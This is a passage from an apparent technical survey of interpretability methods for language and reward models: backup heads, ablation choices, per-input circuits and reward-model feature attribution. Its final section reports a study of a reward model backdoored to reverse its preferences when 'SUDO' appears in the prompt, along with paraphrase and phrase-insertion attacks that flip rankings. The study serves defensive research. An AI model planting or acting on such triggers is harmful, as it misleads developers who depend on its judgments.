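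In a network, holding a backup component at its original activation reveals the effect that the backup would otherwise hide. It also distinguishes backups from duplicates. Suppose component B sends 0 in the untouched run and would send 3 only if component A were missing. Freezing B at 0 raises the effect of removing A from 0 to 3. If B is instead a duplicate that already sends 3, freezing it leaves that effect at 0.

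Researchers rarely know in advance which components to freeze, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices. The name movers' effect then rises to 1.16 and the backups' falls to 0.60. Freezing worked less well for finding circuits. It lowered every quality score on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, while on Qwen3-1.7B it made circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two scores. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated these scores with nothing frozen, so a component whose loss the network can compensate for scores poorly even if it produced the output.

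A backup is hard to find while the heads it backs up are still in place. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers specifically.

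Some heads labeled "backup" have an effect even when the heads they back up are working. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were missing.

A dormant backup, like Billy's throw, is not a cause of the preference that actually occurred. But it matters to a developer who wants to remove the preference, because the backup can still produce it after the primary component is gone.

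### What counts as removing a component

All these conclusions assume a particular replacement activation. Dyrkolbotn's variant of the poisoning case shows how much such a choice can matter. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, that change alone would have saved Bob, and under Halpern's newest version Jane is not part of the cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both had acted differently, and Jane becomes part of the cause. Replacing a component's activation with zeros is like letting Julie give nothing, while replacing it with the activation from the other answer may remove only part of the signal, like letting her give half a dose.

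The choice of ablation method may matter less on average. Li and Subramani found that the drops in accuracy from zeroing components correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with those from setting them to their average activations. But agreement across datasets doesn't guarantee agreement on a single input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that patching and zeroing the same circuit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model had clearly different effects on all five instances tested.

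*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports more stable results from zeroing neurons than from replacing them with their average values, and uses zeroing. This stability is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the zeroed network resembles any state the model enters naturally.

Putting a network into an unnatural state can give a component an effect it never has in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total output means class A. Natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit, examples of class B activate none, and no natural example activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B examples switches both to class A, which seems to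 confirm that this difference encodes the class. One example switches through the first unit, as it might in a natural case, but the other switches entirely through the third unit, a pathway the network never uses on its own.

Combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one. For example, if a component's natural activations fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a point outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far the altered activations are from natural ones and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. Joint ablation needs particular care because it replaces more of the network at once.

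### When redundancy disappears into an average

Averaging can hide redundancy even when every replacement is sound. Take 100 pairs with a margin of 3 each, and suppose that removing A lowers the average margin by 1.5, removing B lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 3. It looks as if the two components share the work equally on every pair. At least three different situations fit these averages:

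| What happens on the pairs | Effects of A and B on single pairs | Interaction on single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1.5 on every pair | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 |
| Half the pairs rely on A and half on B | 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 | 0 |
| Either suffices on half the pairs, and the other half need both | 0 and 0, or 3 and 3 | 3 or −3 |

The max rule produces the second row if, on each pair, one signal is 3 and the other is 0. In the third row, the positive and negative interactions cancel, so even the average interaction is zero.

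To tell these cases apart, a researcher can score each pair untouched, without A, without B, and without both, then plot A's effect against B's with one point per pair. Equal sharing puts every point at (1.5, 1.5), a split between the components puts them at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the mixture in the last row puts them at (0, 0) and (3, 3). A's effect alone can't distinguish the last two rows, because in both it is 3 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest. Real points will be scattered. Repeating the runs with another replacement shows whether each pair stays in its group.

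A researcher has to choose A and B before running the test. At the speed Nadaf reports for noising, trying all 2,016 combinations of two sublayers would take almost 16 hours for one preference pair. Methods that rank heads across a whole task can suggest candidates, but a particular preference pair may depend on components that the ranking left out.

Counting pairs is useful for larger sets too. On IOI, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that removing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the average margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit. The heads outside the circuit raised the margin when the circuit was present but pushed towards the wrong name when it was absent. When they checked each prompt pair separately, the comparison came out the same way on 860 of 1,000, so the average would have given the wrong answer for the other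 140.

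## Do single inputs run on the circuit found for the whole dataset?

Researchers usually build a circuit by averaging scores over a dataset, then judge it by its average faithfulness. Neither step tests whether the network processes every input the same way. Several groups have studied this since 2024, and their results seem to conflict. Some found different circuits for different inputs, while one found that circuits with different parts did the same job. All of these experiments used language models, mostly on short, templated prompts. None used a reward model, so they show what could happen on preference pairs but not how often it does.

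### One circuit, two mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks to see what a standard method would return. The tasks were addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, where the model has to track which object is in which box, with prompts such as "The coin is in box A, the stamp is in box B. Box A contains the". They scored the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a gradient method, kept the top 5% as the circuit, and measured its faithfulness on new prompts from each task. A negative score means the circuit did worse than a baseline in which every component is ablated.

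| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, which is good evidence that the model adds and binds in different ways. Yet the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so its scores alone give no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Comparing its edges with those of the other two circuits does reveal the mixture, since 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

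The circuit found for a mixture doesn't always combine the two mechanisms. With a cruder gradient method, the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, even though half of the data was entity binding. A single score for the whole mixture would fall between the two and wouldn't reflect how the circuit does on either task.

Circuit discovery can recover a mechanism that fewer than half of the examples use. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of 30% IOI prompts and 70% repeated sequences was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. This is a problem when investigating a strange score, because a strange pair may well depend on a rare mechanism.

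### Variants of one task

Nobody would normally study addition and entity binding as one task. To look for the same problem within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. In IOI prompts, for example, they added a third person or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In entity binding, they varied which of eight boxes the prompt asked about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. With $f(C_i, D_j)$ for the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts, a transfer from $i$ to $j$ failed if

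$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j).$$

The left side is how far the foreign circuit falls short of the home circuit. The noise floor $\epsilon$ is the difference that two random resamples of the test prompts would rarely exceed with the same circuit.

In 43 of the 136 comparisons across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions. In 86 they transferred in only one, and in 7 they failed in both. Four of those seven failures were in indirect object identification (IOI). In GPT-2 small, the circuit for ordinary names scored 0.56 on the "Person X" prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.83. On ordinary names, the "Person X" circuit scored 0.60 and the ordinary-name circuit scored 0.73. The other three failures were in entity binding, and all involved questions about the last box.

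Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. It can also mean that the search found a better circuit in one case than in the other. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on IOI prompts where the subject is named first scored 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the circuit found on that mixture scored 0.73. The noise floor does not account for such differences, because it reflects the choice of test prompts and not the chance that a second search would find a different circuit.

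The rule also counts only shortfalls as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the last box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, where the home circuit scored 0.80. The rule treats this as a successful transfer, although 1.22 is about as far from a perfect score as 0.80 is. The 86 one-way results are therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the 7 double failures, and a few of the double failures were also narrow.

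### Sorting inputs before averaging

To keep mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version sorts examples by which edges matter on each one:

1. Score every edge on each example separately. This gives about 32,000 scores per example in GPT-2 small and about a million in Llama.
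2. On each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and discard the scores themselves.
3. Compress the marks to 20 numbers per example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each example to the nearest one.
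5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way, and test every circuit on every held-out example.

As a control, they also split the data at random and ran the last step on the random groups.

On a GPT-2 dataset of IOI prompts and repeated sequences, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups had high faithfulness on sequences and close to zero on almost every IOI prompt, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on everything.

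Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups matched the variants well. All of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into a group dominated by one variant. The circuits then clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, sorting the examples was not consistently better than splitting them at random.

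Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the automatic method split these datasets too finely. Nobody would know that number for a collection of preference pairs. They leave open how to assign a new example to a group, which a developer with one puzzling pair would need to do. The second step also discards the signs of effects. Component A from the earlier example, with an effect of +2 on half the pairs and −2 on the rest, would get the same mark on every pair, so the method could separate the two halves only if other components also differed between them.

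### Tracing a circuit for one prompt

Even a well-chosen group still involves an average. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt from one ordinary run of the network. Their method, ACC++, explains why each attention head attends where it does. A head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from tokens with high weights. Each weight depends on a score,

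$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s),$$

where $x_d$ is the vector of the token that the head is updating, $x_s$ is the vector of the token it reads from, and $\Omega$ is a matrix of learned weights. The right-hand side, the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, splits the score into channels. Channel $k$ raises the score when $x_d$ points along $u_k$ and $x_s$ points along the matching direction $v_k$.

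Because $x_d$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each combination of a component and a channel adds its own amount to the attention score. Franco and colleagues call these combinations candidate signals. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then removes candidates one by one, starting with the one with the largest estimated effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit. ACC++ treats $x_s$ the same way and then moves on to the heads that sent the signals, working backward from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer. A typical IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has about 150 edges.

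Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. One order appears in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the other swaps the first two names. They then grouped the circuits by how many edges and channels they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split into two clusters, one for each order, and wording hardly mattered. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording. The grouping depends on the model, so a researcher can't tell which prompts belong together just by reading them.

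The two GPT-2 clusters share many parts, including a name mover head in layer 9, but the signals that reach this head point in roughly opposing directions. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the model has to rely on more general cues about parallel structure. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already described something similar in two example prompts. The same heads took part in both, but with different learned features: one for a name that follows "and", the other for a person likely to be the main topic.

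ACC++ doesn't trace the computation back through an MLP sublayer, so it can show that a signal came from an MLP but not what caused the MLP to produce it. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The removal step only calculates the effect on one head's attention weight, so it doesn't establish what the model would have answered without the signal. In separate tests, though, removing some of the signals often affected performance on IOI.

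### Different edges, interchangeable circuits

Clusters of different circuits do not prove that the computations differ, as the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues showed. In each of five Pythia models, they ran three searches for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, only slightly more than the 0.366 for two from different bands.

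Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges that differed between conditions had different functions. They took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found only for one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should have raised accuracy mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which the researchers call transfer efficiency, was 97%. It was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%.

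A second test, which did not depend on circuits, inserted the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads above the first layer damaged only the copying, and removing the MLPs above that layer damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts of the model.

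The circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This control used tiny networks with two deliberately different rules, so it doesn't show that the tests would detect subtler competition between mechanisms in a large pretrained model. The tests could also miss advantages below roughly 0.01 to 0.03 in accuracy. They did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or in the features inside a component. A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, but both tasks were tested on the same family of models and varied only token frequency.

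### Structure, signal and function

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate differences in structure, signal and function. Two circuits differ in structure if they contain different edges, in signal if the same edges carry different information, and in function if they produce different outputs on the same inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that differed in structure but not in function. Franco and colleagues found differences in signal, even at a component shared by both kinds of prompt. Rai and colleagues tested function and found that some circuits failed on variants other than their own.

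In GPT-2 small, a single set of edges can reproduce the average behaviour on prompts with either order of names, although Franco and colleagues found different signals for each order. When Rai and colleagues ablated each edge directly instead of using gradients, the circuit found on prompts that name the subject first scored 0.94 on those prompts and 0.93 on the other order. The same edges can work for both orders because a circuit test leaves them intact and lets them carry whatever information the prompt produces. The circuit found on the other order scored 0.87 on that order but did not transfer to subject-first prompts, where it scored 0.54.

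The studies also varied different features of the input. Copying a rare token requires the same rule as copying a common one, but swapping the order of two names can change which cues identify the right name. A difference in mechanism is therefore more likely when name order varies.

Overlap between circuits measures only their structure. A transfer test is better because it runs one group's circuit on another group's inputs and checks the output. In Rai and colleagues' data, circuits for adding two and three numbers had an overlap of 0.36 and transferred perfectly in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for the fourth and the last box had a higher overlap, 0.48, but transfer failed in both directions.

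A circuit's success on two groups of inputs doesn't establish that they share a mechanism. The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding works on both tasks, but so would the entire network. Transfer tests are more informative when the circuits are small and come from separate groups.

Differences in circuit size can also make transfer work better in one direction than the other. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer tokens got 92.1% of more common tokens right, while circuits for more common tokens got 71.7% of rarer tokens right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. Rai and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing every circuit at 5% of the edges.

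The test must also remove everything outside the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any selected component, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their shared edges this way, accuracy was higher by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Such a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit seem to work on every input.

### Failures on single inputs

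Transfer between groups still compares averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked single examples for the four larger models, and found that two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of them. Circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band, so the disagreements were not a sign of specialisation. Still, two circuits that are interchangeable on average can give different results on up to about a fifth of the inputs.

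Researchers had already raised this problem in 2024. Miller and colleagues showed that average faithfulness can hide failures on single inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recount. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reported that the published IOI circuit fails systematically on some kinds of ordinary input.

A circuit can also get the right answer in a way that the full model does not. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts that mention both names twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" in the middle. The circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, with a faithfulness of 1.285. On prompts that mentioned the right name three times, faithfulness rose to 2.586. According to the standard account, the circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses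 it and outputs the other one, so it should have failed when both names were repeated.

This happened because testing the circuit meant ablating every path outside it. That left the heads that detect repetition with input from only one token, the second mention of the wrong name, so the circuit could suppress little else. In the full model, those heads also receive input from the repeated right name, and one of the heads responsible for suppression split its attention between the two names. Measuring the overlap between circuits would not have revealed the problem, because when Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original components again, with a few additional edges.

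A developer with one preference pair can run a published circuit on both answers and compare the circuit's margin with the full model's. If the margins differ widely, the circuit doesn't explain that preference, even if it is faithful on average. If they match, the developer still has to check that the match doesn't depend on what the ablation removed, for example by repeating the test with different replacement activations.

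## Which parts of a reward model matter on every pair, and which only on average?

Studies of reward models have mostly examined parts smaller than circuits, such as single sublayers, neurons or learned features, and they usually report averages too. Some of their numbers support a firm claim about a single pair, but others that look equally general were each measured on only one pair.

### Contributions to nearly every margin

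Nadaf used the reward-lens library to compare two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Skywork produces a single score, while ArmoRM combines 19 scores into one. The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better answer in each pair. Nadaf took 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The results for the first three categories were:

| Model and category | Pairs (of 200) with the last MLP sublayer in the top ten contributors | Depth at which half the margin has formed (mean ± standard deviation) | Rank correlation of contributions with patching effects (one pair) |
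|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, helpfulness | 199 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | −0.445 |
| Skywork, safety | 198 | 0.90 ± 0.11 | −0.067 |
| Skywork, correctness | 199 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | −0.255 |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 196 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | −0.282 |
| ArmoRM, safety | 193 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | +0.075 |
| ArmoRM, correctness | 192 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | +0.125 |

The numbers in the first column apply to single pairs almost as well as to the whole set. In Skywork, the last MLP sublayer is among the top ten of 65 components on 198 or 199 of 200 pairs, compared with about 31 if the ten were picked at random. If the sublayer missed the top ten on 3% of all such pairs, a sample of 200 would contain at most one miss less than 2% of the time. So for another RewardBench pair of the same kind, one can be confident that this sublayer is a top-ten contributor before running anything.

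That claim is modest, though, because the count ignores the sign of each contribution, and those in the top ten vary widely in size. On one Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest contributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, all from the last three MLP sublayers. Each of the other seven components in the top ten therefore contributed less than a sixth as much as the largest.

Below the last sublayer, ArmoRM varies much more from pair to pair. On safety pairs, its third most frequent contributor is the attention sublayer in the second-to-last layer, which is among the top ten on 101 of 200 pairs. Assuming that this sublayer is a leading contributor to a given safety margin would therefore be wrong about half the time.

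Nadaf also compared the top ten contributors across categories. Skywork's top-ten lists share nine or ten members, and ArmoRM's share six to eight. Each list summarises a whole category, so two pairs in the same category may have less in common than the lists suggest.

To find where in the network a preference forms, Nadaf applied the reward vector to the residual stream after every layer. This gives a margin at each layer, and the table lists the depth where the margin first reaches half its final value. Skywork's average depths are all close to 0.90, which Nadaf reads as "consistent with a single unified preference mechanism".

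The pairs are less uniform than the mean suggests. Depth cannot exceed 1, so a mean of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.13 means that at least one helpfulness pair reached half its margin by a depth of about 0.73. A late average is also compatible with several mechanisms, since different pairs could depend on quite different heads in the middle of the network and still pass through the same last layers before the score.

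ArmoRM's spread is about twice as large or more. For correctness, at least one pair must have reached half its final margin by a depth of about 0.32, and a single outlier among 200 pairs could not produce the standard deviation of 0.34. Part of this spread may be due to ArmoRM's small final margins on correctness pairs, which averaged only 0.02, the lowest of any category. When the final margin is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to cross the halfway mark.

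### Three patched pairs

The last column of the table comes from a different kind of experiment. Nadaf took the first pair in each category, noised all 64 sublayers one at a time, and compared their ranking by effect with their ranking by contribution. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf's main conclusion is that contributions do not predict causal importance.

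On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest effects came from sublayers at the start of the network: the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09). On the correctness pair, they came from three attention sublayers in the middle (15.75, 13.94 and 13.03). The sublayers that matter most can therefore differ between pairs. One pair per category is too few to tell whether the categories differ in general or only these two pairs do.

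Four of the six correlations are negative, and three of those are statistically significant. But each p-value is calculated from 64 sublayers measured on the same pair, so a low p-value is evidence that the two rankings tend to oppose each other on that pair, not that they do so on others. The abstract mentions about 695 pairs per model just before this result, so a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about all of them. Nadaf acknowledges the limitation and argues that the conclusion is robust because it held in all six combinations of model and category.

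Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of the late MLP sublayers to redundancy, but redundancy cannot explain the last sublayer's small effect, because no later layer can compensate for it. A better explanation is that the patch misses the last token whenever the preferred answer is longer. When the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other answer, so the last sublayer's effect still may not match its contribution.

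The large early effects look suspicious for a similar reason. Skywork's margins on helpfulness pairs averaged 6.4. If swapping in the other answer's activations makes the preferred answer resemble the other one, the preferred answer's score should fall by roughly the margin, but patching the first MLP sublayer lowered it by 30.31. The two answers have different words at the same position, so the patched network may have been processing an incoherent mixture of them. Repeating the experiment on a few dozen pairs, with the last tokens aligned, would show how much of the negative correlation is real.

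The library's built-in tests for bias use even fewer pairs. They measure bias with Cohen's d, the mean difference in score divided by the standard deviation across pairs. For sycophancy, d is −5.82 in Skywork and −11.92 in ArmoRM, from two pairs each. For repetition, d is infinite because the test has only one pair, so the standard deviation is zero. Nadaf calls the infinite values artefacts and recommends at least 30 pairs per test.

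### Weights that change with the prompt

ArmoRM's variation between pairs is partly there by design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict separate ratings for 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network, the gate, reads only the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. With $g_j$ for the weight of objective $j$ and $r'_j$ for its adjusted rating, the margin is

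$$m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{19} g_j(x_i)\,\big[r'_j(x_i,y_i^+) - r'_j(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

Both answers in a pair get the same weights, but the weights can differ between prompts. Suppose there are only two objectives, and a refusal beats a detailed reply by 3 points on safety but loses by 2 on helpfulness. On a dangerous prompt, with weights of 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, the refusal leads by 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. On a harmless prompt, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it trails by 1.5. The ratings are the same in both cases, so they can't explain either preference on their own.

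Nadaf's method needs a single reward vector, and for ArmoRM it uses the mean of the 19 objectives' vectors. In the example, equal weights would put the refusal ahead by 0.5 on both prompts, which is the wrong size for one and the wrong sign for the other. Nadaf acknowledges that no single direction can represent the gate and offers the mean as an approximation for aggregate analysis. But ArmoRM's contributions and depths in the table still describe an equally weighted score that the model does not output. To explain one pair, a researcher should use the gate's weights for that prompt.

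Noising cannot change the weights, because the gate reads the network's state at the end of the prompt, which is the same for both answers. If a component detects dangerous prompts and raises the weight on safety, noising would miss this effect, however much the preference depends on it. Zero ablation could reveal it.

ArmoRM's correction for verbosity works only on average. Wang and colleagues found that wordier answers got higher ratings on most objectives, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective's rating. For each objective, they chose the multiple that left no rank correlation between the adjusted rating and verbosity over a reference dataset. On a single pair, the subtraction can be too large or too small.

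ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. Wang and colleagues did not test a version with fixed weights, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the gate.

### Neurons for refusing and for helping

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* covers far more models but reports results only by task. The researchers trained 54 reward models from six small language models, with three random seeds each. They trained a third on helpfulness comparisons, a third on harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both. For each kind of model, they zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

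In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on eight harmlessness tasks by an average of 13 points. Accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on six of the tasks and rose by 25 and 27 points on the other two, where the request only sounds dangerous and the right choice is the helpful answer. The neurons therefore seem to favour refusals whether or not refusing is right, so they raise accuracy on some tasks and lower it on others.

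Another possible explanation is that zeroing a tenth of the neurons mostly made the models' choices more random. Five of the tasks compare two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy moved towards 50% on all five, falling from between 89% and 99% to about 70% on four of them and rising from 6% to 33% on the other. Removing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, which shows that the selected neurons matter but not that they have a particular role in refusal.

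The task averages can still say something about pairs. On the task where the model should refuse, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2%. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the neurons were necessary for between 28% and 29% of the correct rankings. The range is narrow because the models had almost no wrong rankings that the ablation could have put right. For a correct ranking drawn at random from this task, the odds are therefore better than two to one that the model would have got it right without these neurons. On a harder safety task, where accuracy fell from 69.7% to 39.8%, the same bounds give anything from 43% to 86%. (These figures pool the results of 18 models, so one model could differ.)

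About half of the neurons in the combined helpfulness and harmlessness sets belonged to both. In the models trained on both kinds of comparison, zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by little more than a point. Part of this gap is due to group size, because when two sets of equal size share half of their combined neurons, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others.

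The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the two sources tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On helpfulness tasks the score was −0.04, so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks. The score also compares only changes in accuracy, and two interventions that both raise accuracy by 5 points may do so on entirely different pairs.

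### Exact contributions, approximate names

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, that makes contributions easy to calculate. They kept the first half of a Llama language model, passed the last token's activation through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, and computed the score as a weighted sum of the resulting features. If $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, its contribution to the margin is

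$$c_j(i) = w_j\,\big[z_j(x_i,y_i^+) - z_j(x_i,y_i^-)\big].$$

The only step after the features is the sum, so setting one feature to zero on both answers lowers the margin by exactly that feature's contribution for that pair. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each answer activates at most 192 of 65,536 features, so at most 384 can contribute to any margin. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. This version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork and 66.5 for ArmoRM.

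The names of the features are less exact. GPT-4o wrote each name after seeing several passages that activated the feature, so the name summarises many texts. Feature 60427, for example, is named "Ethical considerations" and has a positive weight, but one of the passages that activated it is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. If a preferred answer ended with that line, the explanation "the model rewarded ethical content" would be wrong, even though the feature's contribution would be exact. A developer can check the explanation by looking at what activated the feature in that answer.

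Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. A few scores can change a lot without visibly affecting the distribution, but with SARM we can calculate the change for each pair. Multiplying $w_j$ by $a$ changes the margin of pair $i$ by $(a-1)\,c_j(i)$, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive on both answers.

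SAFER, which Shi and colleagues used to rank features by their activation on chosen and rejected answers, cannot provide such a calculation. Its features come from a point three quarters of the way through an ordinary reward model, and the remaining layers may amplify or cancel them. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, so its total activation on chosen answers is at least 3.9 times its total on rejected ones. In one example about classism, Shi and colleagues write that the reward model favoured the chosen answer "due to a strong activation" of this feature. They show the activation but not how much it contributed to the reward or what happens when the feature is removed, so the example doesn't establish that the feature caused the preference.

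Elsewhere they say their method targets "dataset-level safety signals", and their label-flipping experiment supports that aim. When they flipped the labels on the 5% of training pairs that the safety features ranked highest, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety fell from 94.9% to 75.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed above 90%. Flipping a random 5% left safety accuracy at 93.9%. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest feature scores raised safety accuracy to 96.5%.

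### When one set of features has to fit every pair

We found no study that measures how often a circuit identified from many preference pairs fails on individual pairs. The closest experiment, in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), tests a fixed set of features instead of a circuit.

The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until its preference reversed, without changing which answer was better. They used three kinds of alteration. The first paraphrased both answers, focusing on the words to which the score was most sensitive. The second added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one. The third put the word "SUDO" in the prompt of a reward model with a backdoor, meaning that it had been deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when that word appeared.

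For each kind of alteration, they found the sparse autoencoder features whose activation it raised most on average. They then suppressed that same set on every test pair. All the altered pairs started with the wrong preference, so the accuracy afterwards is simply the share of pairs on which suppression restored the right one. On a dataset of harmlessness comparisons, the results were:

| Reward model | Restored after paraphrase | Restored after added phrases | Restored after backdoor |
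|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 29.5% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | 44.0% | 60.5% | not tested |
| Beaver 7B | 25.5% | 39.3% | not tested |
| Backdoored 7B | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |

The backdoor comes close to having one explanation for every pair. One word reverses the preferences, and one set of features accounts for nearly all of the reversals. A paraphrase changes different words in each answer, and the features it shifts most on average restored fewer than half of the preferences in every model. On a second dataset, about truthfulness, the share of preferences restored ranged from 10.6% to 95.5% and was again highest for the backdoor.

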